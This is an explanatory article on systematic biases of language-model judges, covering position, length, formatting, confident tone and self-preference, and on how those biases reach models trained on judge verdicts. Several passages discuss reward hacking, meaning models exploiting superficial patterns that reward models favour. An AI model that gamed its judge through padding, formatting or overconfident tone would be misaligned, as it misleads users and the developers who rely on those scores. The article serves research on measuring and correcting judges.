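# Systematic biases of language-model judges and what they do to the models trained on their verdicts

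## What is a language-model judge, and how do its verdicts become a training signal?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, compares or accepts answers from another model or from itself. Developers use its verdicts to rank finished models and to train models. In training, a program uses the verdicts as evidence of which answers are good and adjusts the model to produce more answers of that kind. Judges are useful for advice, essays and open conversation, where no program can check an answer against a key and human graders are slow and expensive. Judges also have measurable biases, such as favoring longer answers or their own, and a model trained on their verdicts may acquire these biases.

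Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A says in one sentence to boil it for six minutes and then put it in cold water. Answer B gives the same time, adds that an egg straight from the fridge needs a little longer, and ends with a paragraph on the popularity of boiled eggs. The judge receives the question, both answers and a list of grading criteria. In the format of *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a study of grading criteria that models write for themselves, the judge marks each answer pass or fail on every criterion, picks the better answer on each, and then picks an overall winner. If it picks B, the training program shifts the model's weights slightly to make B more probable and A less probable. It does the same for thousands of other prompts. The single update from this prompt favors everything in B, including both the remark about the fridge and the padding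 about popularity. Training can distinguish the two only over many prompts, and only if the judge consistently rewards one and not the other.

### Three forms of judging

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and decides which is better. Many judges return more than a winner. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. Comparing every pair among N answers takes N(N − 1)/2 calls to the judge, which is 28 calls for 8 answers and 120 for 16. NVIDIA's developers therefore compare only some of the pairs, enough to link all the answers to one another, so the number of calls grows in proportion to N. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the judge compares each new answer with one fixed reference answer, which also reduces the number of calls.

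Direct scoring, also called pointwise scoring, needs one call to the judge per answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the judge assign a whole number from 0 to 9. Whole numbers are coarse, so for training they average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. A judge that puts 60% of its probability on 7 and 40% on 8 yields a score of 7.4.

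A rubric splits the question of quality into separate criteria. In *KWBench* (2026), an evaluation of professional knowledge work, the judge (Gemini 3 Flash) receives an answer and a single criterion and returns pass or fail. It does this separately for each of a task's 15 criteria, and a formula combines the results. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), the judge instead receives the whole rubric and returns one overall rating. This takes fewer calls to the judge, but the judge then decides how to weigh the criteria, and its general impression of the answer can influence the rating more. A judge that sees one criterion at a time cannot offset a failure on one point with a success on another, though it can still be too lenient on each.

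The forms also combine. The egg example is a pairwise comparison and a rubric at once.

### Four routes from verdict to trained model

The most direct way to train a model on a judge's verdicts is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label from the judge marking the better answer. For each pair, the training program measures how much more probable the model has made the chosen answer since the start of training, measures the same for the rejected answer, and adjusts the weights to increase the first relative to the second. DPO needs no separate model to assign rewards. In the basic version, the pairs stay fixed throughout, so the judge labels them all before training begins.

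DPO trains a model on the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, illustrates this. Training the model to imitate further reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made it worse, but training it to prefer the same kind of text over much weaker answers from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B made it better. The developers needed no judge for those pairs because they assumed that the larger model's answer was better. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, they added pairs that a judge had labeled, and the two kinds of data complemented each other. The model therefore learns any feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected answers, including length, no matter who or what made the choice.

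The second route puts a reward model between the judge and the model being trained. The judge labels pairs of answers, and the developer uses those labels to train the reward model, which gives any single answer a numerical score. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means a probability of about 73%. The main model then trains by reinforcement learning, writing new answers and receiving the reward model's scores as rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses a ready-made reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. It uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO because the reward then applies to what the model currently writes instead of a fixed collection of pairs.

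Liu, Yu and colleagues built a longer chain of this sort. They used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to grade answers, producing about 164,000 examples that they used to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. They then used the smaller judges' verdicts as rewards to train models from the Llama and Qwen families. A bias in the first judge reaches these final models only if it passes through both rounds of training, and the smaller judges can add biases of their own.

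In the third route the judge itself hands out the rewards while training runs. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) divides each step into three stages: the model writes answers to a set of prompts, the judge evaluates them, and the training program updates the model, whose new version writes the next answers. A common way to do the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, eight in both studies by Liu and colleagues and 32 in the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model from Z.ai. Each answer's reward r_i then becomes an advantage relative to its group:

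A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a judge gives four answers the scores 5, 6, 6 and 9, the mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the fourth answer more probable and the others less probable, especially the first. Only differences within the group matter, so if the judge gives all four answers a 9, they provide no training signal. *Olmo 3* drops such groups from training.

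The price of this route depends heavily on the judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric grading, 50 training steps on about 320 prompts cost roughly $12 in fees for the judge, a small Gemini model. Liu, Yu and colleagues used judges that reason at length before scoring. These judges occupied four servers with eight graphics processors each, as many as the training itself, for runs of about 120 hours.

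The fourth route uses the judge as a filter. The developer generates many samples, keeps those that the judge accepts, and trains the model to imitate them. This is called rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes using it for tool use. Simulated agents attempt tasks with simulated users and tools, a judge checks each attempt against the task's rubric, and only the attempts that pass enter the training data. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of failure, the model is trained to imitate that failure.

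Reinforcement learning usually includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which reduces the reward more the further the trained model's probabilities move from those of the starting model. A weight, β, sets the strength of the penalty, which disappears when β is zero. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, so its reward from the judge can rise only a little, whether or not the rise is deserved. DPO has a similar restraint because it measures every change against the starting model.

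Developers differ on whether to use the penalty. Liu, Harrington and colleagues keep it in their training objective. Liu, Yu and colleagues set β to zero by default because the penalty brought no improvement, and *GLM-5* removes it from the reasoning stage to speed up learning. *Kimi K2* uses a related term that measures distance from the previous version of the model instead of the original one, which steadies each step but does not keep the model close to the original.

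### From Constitutional AI to present practice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, uses labels from people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of those labels with a language model's. The model compared pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices helped train a reward model. This became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, uses the term both for labels that train a reward model and for rewards that come directly from the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a single model write answers, score them, and train by DPO on its own choices for several rounds.

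Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when models replace human judges, the training target changes from a simplified version of human values to a simplified version of another model's approximation of those values. The target then includes that model's blind spots and habits of language.

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show that the practice has become common among developers that publish their models' weights. They often call the judge a generative reward model because it writes text, typically some reasoning, before giving a score. Several developers let the model judge itself. Kimi K2 ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. During training, its developers keep updating the model's judging with results from tasks that a program can check, hoping that the improvement carries over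 to essays and conversation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models, for tasks that are hard to verify, with the model being trained. The model grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging alongside its writing. The developers describe the scoring as highly robust with only a small set of human annotations. In both cases the judge changes during training, so its biases may change too.

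Other developers use a different model as the judge. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA rewards its model using verdicts from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, which NVIDIA trained further as a judge. The judge compares all pairs of answers to each prompt. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI used the older Kimi K2 to check answers to visual puzzles when training its successor. Moonshot also extended generative judges from chat to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts.

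| Report | What judges the trained model | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | Kimi K2 itself | Pairwise, against rubrics |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, further trained | Pairwise, with scores |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | A generative reward model | Comparison with a fixed reference |
| *GLM-5* | Rules, reward models and generative judges together | Mixed |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Generative reward models; Kimi K2 for visual puzzles | Graded, under several rubrics |
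| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, further trained | Pairwise, all pairs |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The model in training | Rubric-guided |
| *Rufus-Air* | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | One number per answer |

These systems rarely rely on a judge alone. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, most of the developers use one, and they use the judge for the rest.

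The choice of judge affects the trained model even when everything else stays the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, five times on medical questions with the same rubrics but a different judge each time: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B or gpt-oss-120b. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, up from 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge. The scores should be read with caution because GPT-4o-mini, one of the five judges, also graded the test.

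### What counts as judge bias

Judge bias is a systematic tendency to favor answers with a feature that the grading criterion does not count as merit. To measure it exactly, one would take many pairs of answers that are equally good under the criterion and differ only in that feature, have the judge score each answer repeatedly, and average the difference in scores. If the average is zero, the judge has no bias for or against the feature. When the judge picks a winner from each pair instead of scoring the answers, the bias is how far the win rate of answers with the feature is from one half.

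Random error is not bias under this definition. A judge may give the same answer a 6 on one occasion and a 7 on the next, but such errors point in no particular direction, so they tend to cancel over thousands of prompts, although they slow learning. A bias pushes scores in the same direction every time, so a judge can give steady scores and still be biased. *GLM-5* reports that its conventional reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit through superficial patterns than its generative judges, whose verdicts vary more.

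Bias is also narrower than what Wang and colleagues call the proxy gap, the difference between what the developers want from an answer and the reward it receives. That gap includes random error, as well as cases where the judge applies the criterion faithfully but the criterion leaves out something important.

A judge's preference for certain answers is not a bias if those answers are better. A strong model that picks its own answer over a weaker model's in 80% of pairs may be right every time. Checking this requires a measure of quality that does not depend on the judge, such as an answer key or careful human grading.

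Disputes about the standard itself are harder to settle. The rubrics for *Kimi K2* prohibit disclaimers and hedging phrases, and its developers acknowledge that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. The developers of *Step 3.5 Flash* instead give zero reward to answers with overconfident claims. A judge that marks down a cautious answer under the Kimi rubrics is applying its criterion correctly, so any objection should be to the rubric. The judge would be biased if it favored a confident tone more than the rubric calls for. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, because Kimi K2 may weigh the rubrics against its own prior preferences, which are not written in any criterion.

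The definition is hardest to apply when an answer is longer because it is more complete. In the egg example, answer B included a useful fact about the fridge that A lacked. If the criterion counts completeness, the judge may properly give B extra credit for that fact, even though it adds length. B's closing paragraph on the popularity of eggs deserves no credit, so one can test for bias by deleting it and having the judge score B again. If the score falls, the difference is verbosity bias; if it stays the same, the judge was rewarding content. Counting how often longer answers win cannot distinguish these cases, because in ordinary data longer answers often do contain more useful content.

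A judge that treats length as a sign of completeness might also be right about most pairs and still be biased, because it would favor the longer answer when the content is equal. What counts as a bias also depends on the criterion. One of Kimi K2's core rubrics favors succinct answers without unnecessary detail, so under that rubric the remark about the fridge could count for or against B, depending on whether the user needed to know. The judging prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* includes an instruction to disregard length, polish and style unless a criterion explicitly mentions them. That instruction defines what would count as a bias, but it does not guarantee that the judge will comply.

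## How strongly do judges react to the order and the length of answers?

Position bias is the easiest judge bias to measure, because swapping the order of two answers doesn't change the answers themselves. In the swap test, the judge compares the same two answers to a question twice, once in each order. A judge without position bias picks the same answer both times. Length bias is harder to test, because making an answer longer usually changes its content.

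### The swap test by hand

Suppose a judge compares six pairs of answers in both orders and may not declare a tie.

| Pair | Winner with X first | Winner with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Same answer |
| 2 | Y | Y | Same answer |
| 3 | X | Y | First position twice |
| 4 | X | Y | First position twice |
| 5 | Y | X | Second position twice |
| 6 | X | X | Same answer |

The consistency rate is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins both times, here 3 of 6, or 50%. The first position wins both verdicts in pairs 3 and 4, neither in pair 5, and one of the two in each consistent pair. That makes 7 wins in 12 verdicts, or 58%. The first-position lean is the distance from one half, about 0.08. In general,

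lean = (F − S) / 2N

where N is the number of pairs, F the number in which the first position wins twice, and S the number in which the second does. A judge with equal F and S has no lean, however often it changes its verdict, so a tester needs both figures.

### Position bias in 2023 and since

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran an early test of whether judges change their verdicts when two answers swap places. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, twice. They then showed each pair of very similar answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the changed verdicts favored the first answer. GPT-4 favored whichever answer came first on 30% of pairs and whichever came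 second on 5%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer on 75%, but much of this was a preference for the name "Assistant A", since the figure fell to 11% when the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a conservative remedy that counts a win only if the answer wins in both orders and otherwise records a tie. In the table above, X would win two pairs, Y would win one, and three would be ties.

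The best judges of 2025 and 2026 have almost no lean toward either position on the same questions. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, with built-in reasoning switched off. The size of the lean, reported without its direction, was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The favored position therefore won about 69% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts, but the model agreed with itself almost perfectly (0.992) when it saw the same pairs in the same order.

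Other recent tests found frequent changes of verdict:

- In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.
- *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers that contain advertising, found an average of 31% across eight judges. The steadiest judge still changed on 24%.

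Which position a judge favors depends on the material as well as the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where the same model judged pairs of summaries twice, it chose the second position both times on 273 pairs and the first position both times on only 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the split was 794 to 1, although its position bias on MT-Bench was only 0.041. A developer therefore cannot measure a judge's position bias on one kind of text and use that figure to correct its verdicts on another.

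### Close pairs and distant pairs

Reordering the answers changes a judge's verdict mostly when the answers are close in quality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) found this across 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The quality gap strongly affected position bias, while the length of the text affected it weakly.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used human ratings of school texts and student essays to measure how far apart the two texts in each pair were. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. For the small Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 9% and 46%.

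They argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 0.1 gives the better text only a 52.5% chance of winning, so the two verdicts are almost equally likely. A gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance, so a reversed verdict is strong evidence of a mistake. Across their 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few data points.

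The changed verdicts followed a pattern, however. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it favored the first text in 97% of cases on the school texts and in 3% on the essays. A judge that cannot separate two answers seems to choose by position, and the position it favors seems to depend on the task. Preference data often pair two answers from the same model to the same prompt. Such answers tend to be similar, so position can decide many of the labels.

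A wide gap in quality between two answers helps only if the judge can perceive it. JudgeBench pairs an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one on difficult questions. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the median share of changed verdicts rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed a smaller share of their verdicts there than on MT-Bench.

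This dependence on closeness also explains a result that seems to contradict the rest. Soumik (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. That test used identical answers and allowed ties. Zheng and colleagues had already found that their judges always returned a tie for identical answers but changed their verdicts on similar ones. Judges have more trouble with answers that differ visibly but have no obvious winner.

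### Why a correlation between length and score proves little

No test isolates verbosity bias the way swapping the order of two answers isolates position bias. The simplest measure, the correlation between an answer's length and its score, also reflects any useful content that the extra length brings. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found that length correlates strongly with win rate on MT-Bench for both human annotators and a language-model judge.

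A small model of scoring shows the difficulty. Let a judge's score be

score = q + b·L + random error

where q is the quality of the answer, L its length in hundreds of words, and b the verbosity bias. A straight line fitted to score against length has the slope

b + Cov(q, L) / Var(L)

The second term is how much quality rises with each extra hundred words. If it is 0.5, an unbiased judge shows a slope of 0.5. If quality falls by 0.3 per hundred words, a judge with a bias of 0.3 toward longer answers shows no slope.

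A judge whose verdicts barely correlate with length difference may still favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges and suggest that verbosity has become a much smaller practical concern, though they caution against generalizing beyond their one grading prompt. Two of those judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.001 and 0.003, but both strongly preferred the longer answer when Soumik gave them pairs with equal content and unequal length.

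### Three ways to hold content fixed

AdapAlpaca, a version of the AlpacaEval test described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Its developers attribute most of the advantage of long answers to the additional information in them. Matching answers by length makes the comparison of two models fairer, but it cannot by itself measure the judge's length bias, because the answers in each pair are about the same length.

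A padding test lengthens an answer while trying to keep its content the same. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) has a model add relevant but redundant sentences, with no new information or change of style, and the judge then compares the padded answer with the original. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list, and put the rephrased items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Repetition makes an answer slightly worse for most readers, so a judge that prefers the original is not necessarily biased toward short answers.

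Length-controlled regression works on ordinary answers. Dubois and colleagues introduced it for AlpacaEval in 2024. In simplified form, it fits the judge's verdicts on models A and B to

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = θ + φ·tanh(ΔL / s)

Here θ is A's advantage apart from length, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight of length in the verdicts. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length has little effect once one answer is already much longer than the other. The full version adds a term for the difficulty of each prompt. The analyst sets ΔL to zero and recalculates to get a length-controlled win rate. If θ is 0 and φ is 0.5, model A wins 59% of comparisons when its answers are one standard deviation longer, and 50% after the correction. The regression does not separate padding from useful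 detail, so φ also includes credit that longer answers deserve.

### Counting only verdicts that were right before the change

All these methods can confuse a biased judge with a poor one. A judge that prefers a long wrong answer may like its length or may simply have missed the mistake. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, address this with JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. They start from pairs that people have ranked. For features such as length, a model rewrites the better answer to have less of the feature and the worse answer to have more. A second model then rechecks each pair, and the researchers discard those whose ranking no longer holds. Of 500 pairs for length, 291 remained. The measure is

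bias sensitivity rate = pairs right before and wrong after / pairs right before

Suppose a judge is right on 60 of 100 pairs, and the rewriting makes 15 of those verdicts wrong. Its rate is 15/60, or 25%. The calculation excludes the 40 pairs it misjudged from the start. If they were counted, a judge with weak knowledge would appear heavily biased even if it ignored length.

Counting only the pairs a judge first got right does not remove random error. A judge that tossed a coin would get half the pairs right and then get half of those wrong on the second judgment, for a rate of 50% with no bias. Zhou and colleagues therefore also count changes from wrong to right. Over all biases, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a clear pull toward the added features. For the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 288 and 243, a difference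 that chance could produce, so much of its 11% overall rate may be noise.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | First position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 52.8% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 7.9% |
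| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | – |

The position column comes from a different procedure. Each pair starts with the better answer first, and the tester then swaps the two answers. This can detect a bias toward the first answer but not toward the second, because a judge that favors the second answer would tend to pick the better one more often after the swap.

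Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, did worse than most general models. Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning for the low rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. But Kimi K2, which does not reason at length before answering, had nearly the same overall rate as o4-mini (12.4% against 12.3%), so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

### Length and prompted judges

General models prompted to act as judges now differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers, as well as in how strongly. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Three judges favored the longer answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Llama 3.3 70B +0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward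 the shorter answer at −0.12, and GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04.

Claude's lean toward short answers amounts to six verdicts out of 50, too few to establish a general preference. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer off partway, and all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Claude's verdicts on the expanded pairs therefore do not come from a bias against all long text.

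Judges that assess images along with text have the same weakness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them more vulnerable to verbosity than to position.

### Length and reward models

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so the order of two answers cannot affect it, but their length can. In JudgeBiasBench, added length overturned between 12.5% and 38.2% of correct preferences, depending on which of seven reward models was tested. The lowest rate was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which supplies the rewards in *Rufus-Air*.

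*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer reward models penalize length. The study used school mathematics problems, where a solution can be made longer without changing its answer. Each problem had an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

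| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects length alone. The other four models lost 7 to 25 points when the correct solution became longer. Fein and colleagues attribute these losses to overcorrection, because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

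Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 appears in both studies with opposite results. It had the highest length rate of the reward models in JudgeBiasBench, where the worse answer was padded, but it penalized padding most severely in the mathematics test. The difference in subject matter may explain this. The rewriting may also have made the better answers worse, since JudgeBiasBench shortened them, perhaps removing useful detail, and the mathematics test filled them with clumsy repetition. Neither result justifies describing the model simply as biased toward long or short answers.

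The raw correlation between reward and length is misleading here too, because the correlation among answers to the same prompt is the relevant one for whether a trained model's answers grow longer. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B tended to give longer answers higher rewards (a correlation of 0.27), although it penalized padded mathematics. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

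### Formatting and confident tone

Formatting can sway judges more than length does. Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and with markdown, which produces headings, bullets and bold type. On the same scale as before, the lean toward markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Some preference for markdown might be legitimate, since headings can make an answer easier to read, but the first four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people who reviewed 30 of the pairs.

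Tone strongly affects the scores that reward models give. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared them with incorrect answers stated plainly, the share of comparisons that the correct answer won fell by an average of 23 percentage points. Hedging also lowered the reward for wrong answers. In more than 99% of cases on multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong answer a higher reward when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged.

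## Do judges favor their own answers, or only better answers?

Self-preference is harder to measure than position or length bias because answers by different models differ in quality as well as authorship. A study must therefore estimate how often the judge's own answers are better.

### Why a good model can look biased

The simplest measure of self-preference is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus its win rate for other models' answers. If a judge's own answers are better in 70 of 100 pairs and it always picks the better answer, it gives itself 70 wins and its opponents 30. The difference is 40 percentage points, even though the judge is unbiased. A weaker judge might have the better answer in only 30 pairs but pick its own in those 30 and in 15 others. The difference is then 45 minus 55, or −10 points, but 15 of the judge's wins were undeserved.

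Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the Surface* that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own AlpacaEval answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. By the simple measure, it favored itself by 4.6 points. But a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

### Subtracting an outside panel's verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the panel's win rate for the judge's answers from the judge's own figure. They call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge. Their panel consists of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In the Bradley-Terry terms used for reward models,

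DBG = average over prompts of [σ(d + b) − σ(d)], with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

where d is the quality lead of the judge's answer and b is the bonus the judge gives it for being its own. The same bonus changes the win rate less when the quality gap is wide. A bonus of 0.4 raises a deserved win rate of 50% to 60%, but one of 88% only to 92%.

This makes DBG scores hard to compare across models. Qwen2.5-32B scored +2.6 points with a panel win rate of 60.2%, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored only +0.6 with a panel win rate of 92.4%. If the quality gap were the same on every prompt, both scores would correspond to a bonus of about 0.1. The evidence for a bonus in either model is thin, since 0.6 points is three verdicts out of 500.

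The panel also makes mistakes. On 100 prompts, it preferred the larger of two Llama models 66% of the time and human annotators preferred it 63% of the time, but the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. A DBG score of two or three points could come from the panel's errors.

Very high DBG scores have a different problem, because they may reflect an inability to judge. A judge that picked at random would choose its own answers half the time, so it would score close to 50 if those answers almost never deserved to win. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased toward themselves, but the 0.5B model may have scored high because it couldn't tell which answers were better.

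### A regression on human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to estimate quality. Trained raters, three to an answer, scored 5,364 answers from nine models on six qualities, including completeness and correctness. The nine models scored the same answers. In simplified form, the regression is

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (only if the answer is the judge's own) + error

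Here a is how lenient or strict the judge is in general, β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is self-preference. With a = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, if two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B undervalued its own answers, especially when judging how faithful they were to the material in the prompt. The self-preference was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.90 and 1. But the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as small, so self-preference could reverse their ranking.

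Noise in the human ratings can produce a false γ, because it makes β too small and the regression then counts some of a good model's real quality as self-preference. If the true β is 0.8, noise halves it, and the judge's own answers really are 0.05 better on average, an unbiased judge gets a γ of 0.02. The raters' agreement averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although this measure tends to be low when most answers get similar marks. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they found similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from other families of models. This makes it less likely that human noise explains the whole effect.

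### Justified and harmful self-preference

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the need to estimate quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. They calculated two rates from the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct:

- justified share = times the judge picked its own answer and was right / times it picked its own answer
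- harmful rate = times the judge picked its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a justified share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because the model was usually right. Suppose a judge has the correct answer in 90 of 100 pairs, and picks its own answer in all 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Its justified share is 92% (90 of 98), and its harmful rate is 80% (8 of 10). Across the 11 judges, better problem solvers had a higher justified share. On mathematics and factual questions they also had a higher harmful rate, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

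A judge can give a harmful verdict without favoring its own answers. A model that makes an algebra mistake while solving a problem may repeat it while checking the solution. It would then prefer any answer containing that mistake, no matter who wrote it. Testing for favoritism therefore requires comparing a judge's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on other models' wrong answers.

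### The rubric study

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) made this comparison for judges that mark one criterion at a time. They used 12 models from five families and had each model both generate answers and judge them.

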